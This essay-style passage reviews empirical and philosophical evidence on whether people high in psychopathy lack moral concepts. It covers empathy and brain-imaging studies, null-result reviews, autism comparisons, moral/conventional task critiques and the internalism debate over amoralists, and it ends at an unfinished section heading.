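People's palms sweat slightly more when something arouses them, and electrodes on the hand can measure the change. This measurement is useful for studying people who score high on psychopathy, because a sweat response is harder to fake than an interview answer.

In *The Psychopathic Individual*, Blair and colleagues (1997) showed distressing, threatening and neutral slides to 18 prisoners with high psychopathy scores and 18 other prisoners. The high scorers responded less than the other men to the slides showing distress, but the two groups responded similarly to the threatening and neutral ones.

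Blair's theory requires roughly this pattern, in which people respond weakly to victims but otherwise react normally. The evidence for the normal reactions is weaker than the evidence for the weak response to victims. With 18 men in each group, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the response to threat, so the high scorers may have been less responsive to unpleasant things in general. Another limitation is that skin conductance measures how aroused people are, not what they feel. Pity, disgust or excitement might make a man sweat when he sees a picture of someone crying.

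### Recognising fear and sadness

Tests in which people name the emotion in a photograph or video mainly measure cognitive empathy. They have some bearing on Blair's theory, though, because a child who barely reacts to frightened faces has less reason to learn what they look like. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* cites some evidence that people who score high on psychopathy are less accurate at inferring what others feel, and notes that the effects of psychopathic traits on emotion processing do not always replicate in women.

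Correct answers are also weak evidence that someone processes emotion in the usual way, because a person could learn that wide eyes mean fear the way a colour-blind driver learns that the top light means stop. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two studies in which people with psychopathic traits judged other people's feelings as accurately as comparison groups did, but with unusual brain activity. In one, adolescents with conduct disorder and callous-unemotional traits had a weak amygdala response while evaluating cartoons. The researchers analysed each trial as a whole, so the weak response could have occurred when the adolescents first saw the cartoon or when they then judged it.

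### Imagining pain

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate which brain regions are more active. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men saw photographs of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and similar photographs without an injury. Before each block of photographs, they read an instruction to imagine the events happening either to themselves or to someone else.

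When the men imagined the accidents happening to themselves, high scorers responded at least as strongly as low scorers in several regions that are active when people feel pain. The researchers were surprised that the anterior insula, which helps to register bodily feelings, responded most strongly in the high scorers. When the men imagined the accidents happening to someone else, the high scorers' insula responded less than the low scorers'. In this condition, men with higher scores on the interpersonal and affective items also had weaker responses in the insula (r = −.27) and the amygdala (r = −.26).

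This is probably the best brain evidence for the second step, because it separates other people's pain from one's own. High scorers can evidently respond to the thought of their own finger being crushed. But correlations of this size account for only about 7% of the variance, so many high-scoring men must have responded more strongly than many low-scoring men.

The researchers also found that high scorers had more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. This region responds when people expect a reward, so Decety and colleagues suggest that high scorers may enjoy other people's distress. But the region has several functions, so its activity is weak evidence of enjoyment, and the correlation was again small (r = .21).

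In an earlier study by the same researchers, 80 prisoners viewed injuries and faces in pain, and high scorers had a stronger response in the insula, not a weaker one. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* likewise describes high scorers who responded to scenes of pain with more activity in the insula but less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to represent how good or bad things are. Perhaps high scorers who see an injured hand think of their own hand unless told otherwise. Insula activity may also be a poor measure of empathy, since the region responds to almost anything that grabs attention.

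### Moral judgement in the scanner

A weak response to photographs of injuries would matter more to the argument if it also appeared when people make moral judgements. Harenski and colleagues (2010), in *Aberrant neural processing of moral violations in criminal psychopaths*, scanned 72 male prisoners while they rated the severity of any moral violation shown in pictures. The main comparison was between 16 men with high psychopathy scores and 16 with low scores. In the high scorers, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differed less between moral and non-moral pictures, and amygdala activity correlated less closely with severity ratings, than in the low scorers.

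The second result suggests that high scorers reach their ratings differently. They might, for example, rely more on their knowledge of how severely courts punish each act. But amygdala activity could also be an effect of judging something wrong rather than a cause of the judgement, if another part of the brain makes the judgement first.

Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, tested whether attention makes a difference. They showed 88 prisoners short scenes of one person harming or helping another. In the first half of the experiment the men said whether the scene took place indoors, and in the second half whether the action was wrong. Men with high psychopathy scores answered both questions as accurately as the others.

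Their brain activity did differ. During the question about wrongness, higher scores went with weaker responses in the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps to direct attention. This does not fit a simple theory in which high scorers overlook harm only because they are busy with something else, since the question about wrongness should then have brought their responses closer to normal. During the question about location, higher scores went with a stronger response to harm in the left insula. Yoder and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for the thousands of brain locations they compared, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

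### How often studies find nothing

A few striking studies can give a misleading impression of a field, so several reviewers have counted how often researchers looked for a relationship with psychopathy and found none. Larsen, McLaren, Griffiths and Jalava (2025) did this for 66 studies of empathy and emotion recognition in people assessed with Hare's checklists, and Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises their review. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 MRI studies of the inner surface of the frontal lobes, which includes the ventromedial region. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* gives such a count for brain structure in general.

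| What researchers compared with psychopathy | Number of tests | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy and emotion recognition (Palo Alto University) | 1,672 | 89% |
| Activity in the medial frontal cortex (Deming and colleagues) | 1,322 | 86% |
| Structure of the medial frontal cortex (Deming and colleagues) | 251 | 83% |
| Brain structure in general (Larsen) | 791 | 64% |

The 2025 review found little evidence that people with high checklist scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy. This is a serious problem for the second step if that step means that high scorers have no response to distress, because a missing response should be hard to overlook in 66 studies with 5,711 participants.

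The count of null results is much less informative about a small difference. The average study in the review had about 87 participants. If the true correlation between psychopathy and empathy were −.08 in every study, a standard test with 87 people would miss it about 89% of the time, which is the share of null results the reviewers found. They could not estimate the average effect directly because more than a third of the studies did not report the statistics needed.

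Among the empathy studies, those with low statistical power found significant results more often (19%) than those with high power (11%). A real effect should be easier to find in larger samples, so this pattern suggests that some of the positive results are false. The studies of ventromedial activity showed the opposite pattern. The smallest found significant results in 6% of tests and the largest in 18%, as one would expect from a weak but real relationship.

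The direction of the ventromedial results also fits a weak relationship. Of 455 tests, 34 showed significantly less activity with higher psychopathy and 15 showed significantly more. If there were no relationship, testing at the 5% level would produce about 11 significant results in each direction by chance. But Deming and colleagues found that the significant results were scattered over the medial frontal cortex, which is odd if they all reflect the same fault.

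Empathy tasks looked more promising than other tasks, because 37.5% of the studies that used them found less ventromedial activity in people with higher total scores, compared with 13% of studies overall. Decety's group produced much of this evidence. Three further studies, with 94, 107 and 155 offenders, together included 22 tests of the total score, none of which was significant.

These counts also depend on the reviewers' rules. Harenski's abstract reports that ventromedial prefrontal activity differed less between moral and non-moral pictures in people with high psychopathy scores, yet Deming and colleagues classify all five of the study's tests of the total score in this region as null. This may be because they excluded certain kinds of comparison and required brain-wide results to survive correction for multiple testing.

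### The amygdala and the choice of psychopathy measure

The amygdala is the brain region most important to Blair's theory. Deming and colleagues cite a 2022 review, also led by Deming, as evidence that the amygdala's link with psychopathy is less consistent than researchers had thought. Larsen mentions a 2022 finding that about 70% of tests of amygdala structure were null. Earlier summaries gave a very different impression. Larsen and three colleagues examined 45 review articles and found that only 2.6% of the amygdala results in reviews focused on that region were null.

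Null results for amygdala activity may be due as much to the method as to psychopathy. *Amygdala fMRI* reviews doubts about how well such measurements agree when researchers scan the same people twice. A noisy measure hides real differences between people, so it can neither support the second step well nor refute it.

Differences in how researchers measure psychopathy could also explain the inconsistency, but in the ventromedial studies the share of null results was almost the same for the checklist (89%) and self-report questionnaires (91%). For the region's structure, 72% of checklist results were null, compared with 89% of questionnaire results, but only five studies had used questionnaires. Researchers mostly use the checklist with offenders and questionnaires with the general public, so a difference in results could come from the measure, from the drug use and head injuries common among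 prisoners, or from the small number of very high scorers outside prison.

### The case for a real deficit

Researchers who defend the emotional account can point to pooled results. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues combined brain-imaging studies in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (2021) and found unusual activity in several regions, including the amygdala. Deming and Koenigs pooled 25 studies in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (2020) and found that psychopathy was associated with more activity in regions along the brain's midline.

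Meta-analyses of this kind are used to find where reported differences cluster, so they can fail to show how often studies found no difference. Deming and Koenigs also left out studies that examined only selected regions. Both later worked on the 2024 review, which included those studies and whose conclusion was much more sceptical. An earlier meta-analysis had found less activity in one of the midline regions where Deming and Koenigs found more.

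A better defence is that the deficit is linked to callousness rather than to psychopathy as a whole. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* makes this claim, with support from a recent meta-analysis. It would explain why total scores, which mix callousness with impulsivity and a criminal record, predict so little. The ventromedial studies don't support it, because 91% of their tests of interpersonal and affective traits were null, about the same as for total scores. But those traits include charm and lying as well as callousness, so the claim has not yet been properly tested in that region.

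The best recent evidence for the claim comes from *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026), in which 804 prisoners filled out a questionnaire about themselves. Men with higher interpersonal and affective scores reported less sympathy and concern for unfortunate people. Once the researchers controlled for this, these men were no less inclined than others to consider another person's point of view. They therefore seem to have more trouble caring about other people's feelings than thinking about them.

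Radecki's result need not conflict with the 2025 review. A study of 804 people would detect a correlation of .1 about 81% of the time, while a study of 87 people would detect it only about 15% of the time. The larger study could easily detect a weak relationship that most of the smaller studies would miss.

The result still depends on what prisoners say about themselves. High scorers might play up their toughness or judge their own feelings poorly. If they exaggerated their good qualities, that would hide a deficit rather than create one. Radecki and colleagues accept that self-reports often disagree with performance on empathy tests, and recommend measuring empathy in other ways.

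The researchers also scanned the men's brains. The 178 men with scores of 30 or more had a larger cortical surface than the 289 men with scores of 20 or less, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This was unexpected, since earlier studies had mostly found less grey matter in people with high scores. The pattern of surface area across the brain predicted about 8% of the variation in interpersonal and affective scores among men whose data the researchers had not used to build the prediction. But neither surface area nor thickness was related to the men's answers about empathy. The study links psychopathy to low concern and to brain structure, but it doesn't show that the difference in structure causes the low concern.

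Most of this evidence is about men, but *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports a study of women prisoners. Their psychopathy scores did not predict how strongly their brains responded to pictures of pain, but did predict how activity in different regions rose and fell together, which is harder to interpret as a lack of feeling.

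### Absent and unused empathy

Some of the inconsistency would make sense if high scorers can respond to other people but often don't. *Rational, emotional, or both?* sets out the evidence for this view. People with more psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are explicitly asked to take another person's perspective, but considerably worse when they aren't asked.

An experiment by Meffert and colleagues suggests that something similar is true of feeling. Offenders in a scanner watched films of hands touching each other affectionately or painfully. High scorers' brains responded less than other people's when they simply watched, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to empathise. This agrees with the earlier finding that high scorers could produce various emotional responses on request.

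Decety's results seem to contradict this, because the high scorers in his study responded weakly to another person's pain even when told to imagine it. But Decety told the men whose pain it was, whereas Meffert asked them to share it. A man could follow Decety's instruction by thinking "that's his hand, not mine". Meffert's participants may also have followed theirs by remembering their own pain, in which case the scanner recorded a feeling about themselves.

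A child who can respond normally to others' distress but rarely does may learn which acts are wrong little better than a child who lacks the response. In the learning formula given earlier, a child who always finds victims' distress a fifth as unpleasant as other children do ends up with an aversion to hitting of 0.2 instead of 1. A child who responds at full strength but notices the victim only one time in five also averages 0.2 in the long run, because the aversion weakens each time the child hits someone and nothing unpleasant seems to follow. Both children could grow into adults who give the same unusual answers about the teacher's permission.

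The difference matters more for affective grounding. Someone who cannot respond to suffering has no feeling to connect with the word "wrong", but someone who responds only when prompted has felt it at least occasionally and could learn to make the connection, perhaps quite late in life. Decety and colleagues suggest that therapists could start by asking patients to imagine themselves in pain, which high scorers do respond to, and use that response to help them feel something about what happens to others.

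An adult who is capable of empathy but doesn't use it might still have learned "wrong" entirely from rules, without connecting the word to an empathic response. But high scorers respond strongly when they imagine themselves in pain, which suggests that they know very well what "hurt" means. If people can build the meaning of "wrong" from words like "hurt", as they can build the meaning of "zebra" from other words, high scorers may have everything they need to understand it.

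Researchers would have to measure emotional responses and answers in the same people to connect this evidence with the moral/conventional task. They could record the skin responses of people with high psychopathy scores while testing whether a reminder of the victim changes their answers about whether an act would be acceptable if the teacher permitted it. If the reminder strengthened the skin response but did not change the answers, a lack of feeling at the time would not explain why those answers are unusual.

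## Whether the test measures moral concepts: other groups and other norms

Suppose that people with high psychopathy scores do answer the question about the teacher's permission unusually, and that weak feeling for victims is the reason. This would support the third step of the four-step argument, that they lack the moral concept, only if the test separates people who have the concept from people who don't. One way to check this is to give the test to people who have other difficulties with social life. Another is to ask the same questions about acts other than hitting and talking in class.

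### Autistic children

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social interaction and communication and usually involves restricted interests or routines. Many autistic children have trouble with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, which is a large part of cognitive empathy. In a standard test, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the box has not taken into account her false belief that the marble is still in the basket.

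In 1996 Blair gave the moral/conventional task to two groups of autistic children, one that had passed false-belief tests and one that had failed them. Both groups drew the distinction. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) explain in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* that this was surprising because some theories hold that children learn what is wrong with hitting by imagining what it is like to be the victim.

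Leslie and colleagues repeated part of the study with 17 autistic children and teenagers who had failed false-belief tests and 15 other children aged four and five. The autistic group's average verbal ability was that of a five-year-old. In one moral story, a girl pulls another girl's hair and makes her cry, and in one conventional story, a boy wears pyjamas to school. "Not OK" scored −1 and "OK" scored +1.

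Once the teacher had given permission, both groups averaged −0.41 for the moral stories, meaning that about 70% of answers were "not OK", and 0 for the conventional ones, meaning that half were. Anna, the invented respondent who answers in the typical way, would have scored −1 and +1. The autistic children did as well as the others, but neither group did very well. Each child heard at most two stories of each kind, so the averages are rough, but they are a reminder that ordinary children often fall well short of the textbook pattern.

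In the same study's "cry baby" story, James and Tammy have a cookie each, but James wants both and bursts into tears when Tammy eats hers. If children condemned whatever made someone cry, they would have blamed Tammy, but neither group did. Blair's theory can allow for this, because in it children learn from repeated pairings of an act with distress, and eating one's own cookie seldom upsets anyone. But children in Smetana's experiment condemned the made-up act "dool" after hearing only once that it had made a child cry. Children seem to consider whether the person crying has a fair complaint, which requires more than an emotional response to crying.

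### Autistic adults and their reasons

Neither Blair nor Leslie and colleagues asked the autistic children why the acts were wrong. In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues (2011) asked 20 autistic adults and 33 other adults of similar age and IQ that question. They used two moral stories, two conventional ones and two about disgusting behaviour, such as a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They asked the same questions as the school interview, and participants rated seriousness from 1 to 7 for each story.

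| | Autistic adults | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| **Still not OK with permission (0–2)** | | |
| Moral | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Disgusting | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Conventional | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Seriousness (up to 14)** | | |
| Moral | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Disgusting | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Conventional | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| **Reasons given for the moral stories** | | |
| Someone's welfare | 37% | 77% |
| Rules | 43% | 11% |

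The groups did not differ significantly on permission, though a study of this size would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not. When giving reasons, the autistic adults mentioned the victim's welfare about half as often as the comparison group did. They also took breaches of convention more seriously.

Blair's adult patients were also strict about conventions and said little about victims. Researchers have treated the patients' few mentions of victims as a sign of blunted feeling. Zalla and colleagues explain the autistic adults' answers differently, as they think these adults respond emotionally to distress much as other people do. They suggest that autistic people often manage social life through explicit rules and so cite a rule when asked to explain. Blair's patients might also have cited rules for this reason.

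In another study, *Moral and Social Reasoning in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2011), Shulman, Guberman and colleagues showed ten familiar schoolyard transgressions to 18 autistic participants and 18 others. Both groups thought conventional breaches depended more on context than moral ones did, but the autistic group drew this distinction less sharply. If a weaker distinction showed that a group lacks the moral concept, it would show that autistic people lack it too. Few people would accept that conclusion about a group whose members mostly say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it.

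### The case for affective empathy

Researchers have often contrasted autism with psychopathy. On the usual account, autistic people pass the task and respond to others' distress, despite having trouble working out what others are thinking. People with high psychopathy scores fail the task and respond weakly to distress, though they understand others' thoughts well enough. This would mean that drawing the distinction depends on affective empathy, not cognitive empathy.

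Blair and colleagues conclude only that children can develop an aversion to harmful acts without theory of mind. Grant, Boucher and colleagues (2005), in *Moral understanding in children with autism*, cite Blair's later finding that autistic children have bodily responses to other people's distress, and suggest that such responses may be enough to draw the moral/conventional distinction. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, autism, and basic moral emotions*, goes further and concludes that catching other people's feelings is the only form of empathy anyone needs to acquire moral concepts.

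The autism studies support the claim that a child can pass the moral/conventional task without passing false-belief tests. They can't show that affective empathy is necessary, because that would take people who lack it and fail the task. People who score high on psychopathy measures are supposed to be that group, but the evidence that they lack affective empathy, or that they fail the task, is much weaker. A child also doesn't need to understand false beliefs to see that someone in tears is hurt, so a child who fails the Sally and Anne test can still have a good deal of cognitive empathy.

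The evidence on affective empathy in autism is also mixed. Leslie and colleagues cite studies in which autistic children showed little response to distress, even their own mother's, while Zalla and colleagues cite several in which autistic people reported as much affective empathy as others. If the studies Leslie and colleagues cite are right, autistic children pass the task despite weak affective empathy, and the contrast with psychopathy counts against Blair's theory.

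Describing autism as a lack of cognitive empathy is also out of favour. Many autistic adults pass standard false-belief tests, and on the harder test that Zalla and colleagues used, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. *Seriation, conservation, and theory of mind abilities in individuals with autism* (1996) compared autistic people with people who had intellectual disabilities and with typically developing children, and reported that failing such tests is not unique to autism. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are often bad at understanding autistic people. *Morality in autism spectrum disorder* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies of moral decision making and recommended research that does not start by assuming a deficit. The old description still matters, partly because some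 writers have used autism as a model for machines.

Autistic adults seem to judge some moral cases differently. Zalla and colleagues report that Moran and colleagues (2011) found autistic adults less willing than others to excuse accidental harm. In Young's study, prisoners with high psychopathy scores were more willing than other prisoners to excuse it. Ordinary people fall between the two, so the more natural interpretation is that these groups weigh intentions and outcomes differently, not that either lacks a concept.

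### Spit, flags and dead dogs

The stories about disgusting behaviour come from an experiment that Nichols published in 2002. He thought people treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feeling, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If so, people should judge disgusting breaches of etiquette like moral wrongs. As predicted, participants judged them less permissible, more serious and less dependent on authority than ordinary breaches.

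In the study by Zalla and colleagues, the comparison group's answers about permission put the disgusting acts about 60% of the way from the conventional acts to the moral ones, even though a disgusting act such as spitting in one's own glass injures nobody. On Nichols's view, then, the task separates rules backed by feeling from rules that are not. This view supports the second step of the four-step argument, because it gives emotion a role in the answers, but it weakens the third, because someone could fail the task because they lack the feeling, without lacking any specifically moral concept.

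Feeling may not be the whole explanation. About a third of the reasons the comparison group gave for condemning the disgusting acts concerned health, and a host can't make something hygienic by allowing it. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* mentions rules such as "do not touch the stove", which adults also teach children as absolute. A teacher's permission would not stop the stove from burning anyone. So a judgement can be independent of authority because the act has bad effects that no authority controls, even if they fall only on the person who acts.

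In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published a study of offensive but apparently harmless acts, with participants of higher and lower social class in Brazil and the United States. In two of the stories, as Ramirez describes them, someone cleans a toilet with the national flag and a family eats its dog after it has died. Well-off American students mostly treated such acts as matters of convention or taste. Many poorer participants, especially in Brazil, said the acts were wrong everywhere, even though they could not point to a victim. If the task picks out moral judgements, what counts as one varies a good deal with class and country, and researchers can't decide in advance which stories are moral.

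### A whipping in four questions

Those studies found authority independence without harm, whereas Kelly and colleagues found harm without authority independence in 2007. They asked adults whether it was acceptable for an officer to whip a man who had neglected his duty. According to Sackris, about 10% accepted the whipping when it was set in 2004, and over 50% when it was set 300 years ago. Participants also accepted a sergeant's physical abuse of trainee commandos during mock interrogations far more often if his superiors had approved it.

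Take an invented respondent, Dora, who is one of the people who changed their minds about the whipping:

| Question | Dora's answer | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to whip him today? | No | Either kind of wrong |
| How bad is it, from 1 to 10? | 9 | Moral |
| Why is it bad? | "It would be agony for him." | Moral |
| Was it OK 300 years ago, when the rules at sea allowed it? | Yes | Conventional |

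If Dora answered four such stories in the same way, she would score 0 out of 4 on the last question. Carl, who thinks a teacher can make hitting acceptable, got the same score on the moral stories. But Dora condemns the act severely and for the victim's sake, so nobody would conclude that she doesn't know what "wrong" means. She may think that an officer with no prison on board and a crew to keep alive had few alternatives. Or she may mean only that he was not to blame, given what everyone around him believed.

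### The domain theorists' reply

Turiel and others who defend his account, social domain theory, accept that many real situations mix concerns about welfare with concerns about order, and they don't claim that people condemn every harmful act in every setting. They chose hitting and talking in class because these are clear cases. A whipping at sea is both an injury and a punishment meant to keep a ship safe, so people who weigh these differently will give different answers. People can also disagree about the facts. Blair and colleagues describe a study in which Smetana found that people treated abortion as a moral or a conventional matter depending on whether they thought it had a victim. Those who condemned eating the dog may likewise have thought it wronged the dog.

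Other defenders accept that the features can occur without one another. The philosopher Victor Kumar, for instance, argues that examples that lack one or two of them do not refute the theory. *Representations of moral violations* distinguishes the features people ascribe to moral wrongs from the acts they count as moral wrongs. It presents evidence that people largely agree about the features but differ in predictable ways about the acts. On that view, Haidt's participants shared a moral concept but applied it to different acts.

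Sackris reviews later experiments that give each side some support. Quintelier and Fessler confirmed in 2015 that judgements of wrongdoing shift with local custom. They also pointed out that someone who says hitting would be wrong in another country may just assume that every country forbids it. In 2021 Margoni and Surian found that answers depended on how the question was worded. Participants readily condemned a moral wrong set in another time or place when asked for their own opinion, but treated it more like a breach of convention when asked to judge it within that setting. This supports the suspicion that some of Kelly's participants were making allowances for the officer.

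Margoni had earlier found that older adults judged breaches of convention more harshly than younger adults did, and tended to see them as wrong whatever the authority or context. This bears more directly on psychopathy because it is the same over-classification that Blair's patients showed, in people whom nobody suspects of lacking moral concepts.

The domain theorists' reply convincingly defends the distinction. Most people do treat hitting and talking in class differently, and stories about whipping don't change that. But the reply is less helpful to someone who wants to use the task as a test, because it means that a person's answers depend on what they believe about harm, punishment and legitimate authority. A prisoner who grew up where adults treated a punch between boys as ordinary discipline might see hitting at school as a mixed case, like the whipping, even if most researchers consider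 it a clear one.

### Sackris's argument

Sackris thinks the trouble lies deeper. In his view, moral judgement is not a distinct kind of judgement at all, so no test could reveal that someone has lost the ability to make it. His main argument runs as follows:

1. If people drew a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, the two kinds of judgement should differ in the brain activity that produces them.
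2. The evidence suggests that moral judgements come from general processes, which people also use for other judgements.
3. So people do not draw a meaningful distinction between moral and conventional wrongs.

To support the second premise, he cites several neuroscientists who looked for a moral centre in the brain and concluded that there isn't one. He knows of only one brain study that directly compared judgements of moral and conventional wrongs, and it found that both kinds of judgement largely used the same areas. He admits that such scans may be unreliable and that future findings could change the conclusion.

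The first premise is the weak one. People probably use much the same parts of the brain to decide whether a number is odd and whether it is prime, yet many people have the concept of an odd number without the concept of a prime. The neuroscience is evidence against a dedicated moral faculty that psychopathy could damage without damaging anything else. But someone could still lack a moral concept because they never learned it.

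Besides evidence from the brain, Sackris uses an argument from the philosopher Richard Joyce, who doubts that children could infer the distinction from experience. A child can observe that adults punish some acts more than others, but not that some rules hold everywhere. Levy's comparison with a smashed window suggests that children could infer the distinction after all, because they can see that hitting hurts whatever the teacher thinks.

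He also finds the history somewhat circular, because Turiel took his criteria from philosophers, who then cited Turiel's results as evidence that they had been right. This is partly true, but only the questions came from philosophy. The children could have answered that hitting was fine with permission, but most of them didn't.

The more modest point that survives is enough to cause difficulty for the third step. Sackris suspects that rules differ by degree, and that how people treat a rule depends more on the situation than on what the rule is about. If he is even partly right, a person's score on eight school stories is some evidence of how they saw those eight acts in that interview, but rather little evidence of a general capacity.

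### What a low score could show

Even if the result from Blair's first study replicated perfectly, in large samples and several countries, it would not show which of the people who fail the task lack the moral concept, or whether any of them do. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 people with high psychopathy scores lack the concept, and all 20 fail. A quarter of the other 80 also fail, for some other reason such as general strictness, unusual beliefs about harm or a wish to impress. So 40 people fail, and only half of them lack the concept. Repeating the study would estimate the figure of 40 more precisely, but it would not distinguish the two groups.

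Answers like Carl's would be stronger evidence of a missing concept than strict answers would, especially if he said the same about unfamiliar acts, never mentioned the victim even when pressed, and had nothing to gain by answering that way.

A man who defers to teachers about what is wrong might still have a moral view, though one that most people reject. Some religious believers, who plainly have moral concepts, hold that acts are wrong only because God forbids them. They would fail a version of the task in which God was the authority. To show that the man has no moral concepts, a researcher would need to know how else he uses the word "wrong", including whether he ever thinks an authority has got something wrong.

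## Philosophical arguments about what having a moral concept requires

The third step of the four-step argument is the inference from the first two that people with high psychopathy scores lack the moral concept, and not only the motive to act on it. Even if the first two steps are right, interviews and brain scans can't establish this by themselves, because it depends on what it takes to have a concept. Philosophers disagree about that and have used psychopathy to support opposite answers.

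Some of the disagreement comes from running together four things that a person might have or lack:

1. Using the word correctly: calling the same acts "wrong" as other people do.
2. Having the concept: being able to think that an act is wrong, as opposed to thinking that it is illegal or that people disapprove of it.
3. Grasping why it matters: seeing the victim's pain as a reason against the act.
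4. Being moved: wanting, at least a little, not to do it.

These can occur separately in other areas of life. A child whose parents call certain swear words blasphemous can apply that label correctly without any idea what blasphemy is. An atheist may know exactly which acts Catholics consider sins, and understand what a sin is supposed to be, but doesn't think anything is a sin and has no wish to avoid the acts on the grounds that they are sins.

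### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

According to motivational internalism, making a moral judgement involves being motivated to act on it. On the simplest version, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must want, at least slightly, not to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to help people or to do what is right, so someone without such a desire could make the same judgement without being motivated by it.

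The test case is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. If amoralists are possible, simple internalism is false. Philosophers used to argue about invented amoralists, but psychopathy seemed to offer real ones. *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham 2011) begins with Dan, a well-liked media personality and friend of the psychologist Elton McNeil. At his best friend's funeral, Dan realised that he felt nothing, and he later decided that he wouldn't miss his parents either. He could still talk about right and wrong as other people do.

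Many people would say that someone like Dan knows what is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols told students about a psychopathic criminal who said this about himself, and most of them thought he really understood that hurting people is wrong. That is some evidence of how people ordinarily use the word "understand", though the description may have encouraged them to take the criminal at his word.

A real person is a counterexample to internalism only if they make a moral judgement sincerely and are completely unmoved by it. Many internalists make an exception for people whose depression or irrationality blocks the usual motivation, so the person must also be thinking rationally. A criminal record doesn't show that someone was unmoved, because a man who robs a shop may have felt faintly reluctant but wanted the money more.

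Internalism also gives the third step only limited support. If internalism is true and high scorers are completely unmoved, then they don't sincerely judge that hitting is wrong. But an atheist has the concept of sin without sincerely judging that anything is a sin, so it takes a further argument to show that high scorers lack the concept of wrongness.

### Inverted commas and colour words

Internalists usually reply that amoralists don't make moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Robert Hare who devised the checklist) suggested that such people use moral words only in inverted commas. If calling stealing "wrong" just reports what others say, it is no surprise that the thought doesn't motivate them. Michael Smith defended this reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

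The externalist David Brink had objected that the reply doesn't take the amoralist seriously. Amoralists say they mean what everyone else means. If the only evidence against them is that they aren't moved, the reply assumes internalism, which is the view in dispute.

Smith answered by comparing moral words to colour words. In his example, a woman blind from birth has a device that lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers would say that she has colour concepts, and others that nobody can have them without the capacity for visual experience. Both sides agree about how she uses the words, so her usage can't settle whether she has the concepts. In the same way, an amoralist's correct use of "wrong" doesn't prove that he has the concept.

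The case of the blind woman gives no more reason to believe that high scorers lack the concept than to deny it. That is enough for Smith, who only has to show that the amoralist is not a clear counterexample, but it does not support the third step, which is the claim that high scorers do lack the concept.

Smith's positive argument for internalism starts from the observation that when a good person changes her mind about which of two parties she ought to vote for, her motivation changes too. An externalist has to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about things like honesty and their children's welfare, and that caring about them only because they are right would be a kind of fetish. Externalists can reply that people often have both kinds of concern, particularly when they are unsure what to do. Either way, the argument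 doesn't show what someone without the good person's motives understands. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, has also withdrawn the account in *The Moral Problem* of what makes desires for things for their own sake open to rational criticism.

Moral words may not be much like colour words. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects that responding to what seems morally required is not a response in the sense that seeing a colour is. One difference is that people can give reasons for a moral response. If someone asks why a tomato looks red to you, you can say little beyond describing your eyes and the light. If they ask why it was wrong to trip an old man, you can say that he broke his hip, and a person who felt nothing when it happened can follow the explanation.

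*The Externalist and the Amoralist* objects that externalists do not explain how someone who has a moral belief but no interest in acting on it differs from someone without the belief. One answer is that the belief could affect the person's other moral judgements, such as whether a thief deserves punishment or whether an accident is an excuse. Someone who used "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, could fake those judgements, but would have to keep working out what other people would say.

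Some recent evidence comes from reactions that are hard to fake. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes experiments in which Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tested whether words such as "murder" automatically set off a negative reaction. They did in prisoners with low psychopathy scores, but the effect was much weaker or absent in those with high scores, who reacted normally to unpleasant words and images unrelated to morality. The reaction takes less than a second and is hard to control, so impression management is an unlikely explanation. Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the forced-choice study of prisoners, now concludes that high scorers can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that their moral talk is in inverted commas.

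His own comparison of these reactions to implicit racial bias supports a weaker conclusion. People with implicit bias can sincerely believe in equality and still have automatic reactions that conflict with it. Few would say that they lack the concept of equality, or that they use the word only to report what others call equal. If an automatic reaction can conflict with a sincere belief, the lack of a reaction doesn't show that the belief is insincere. The experiments give better support to the claim that high scorers are less moved by the idea of murder than to the claim that they don't know what is wrong with it.

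### Kumar's argument from natural kinds

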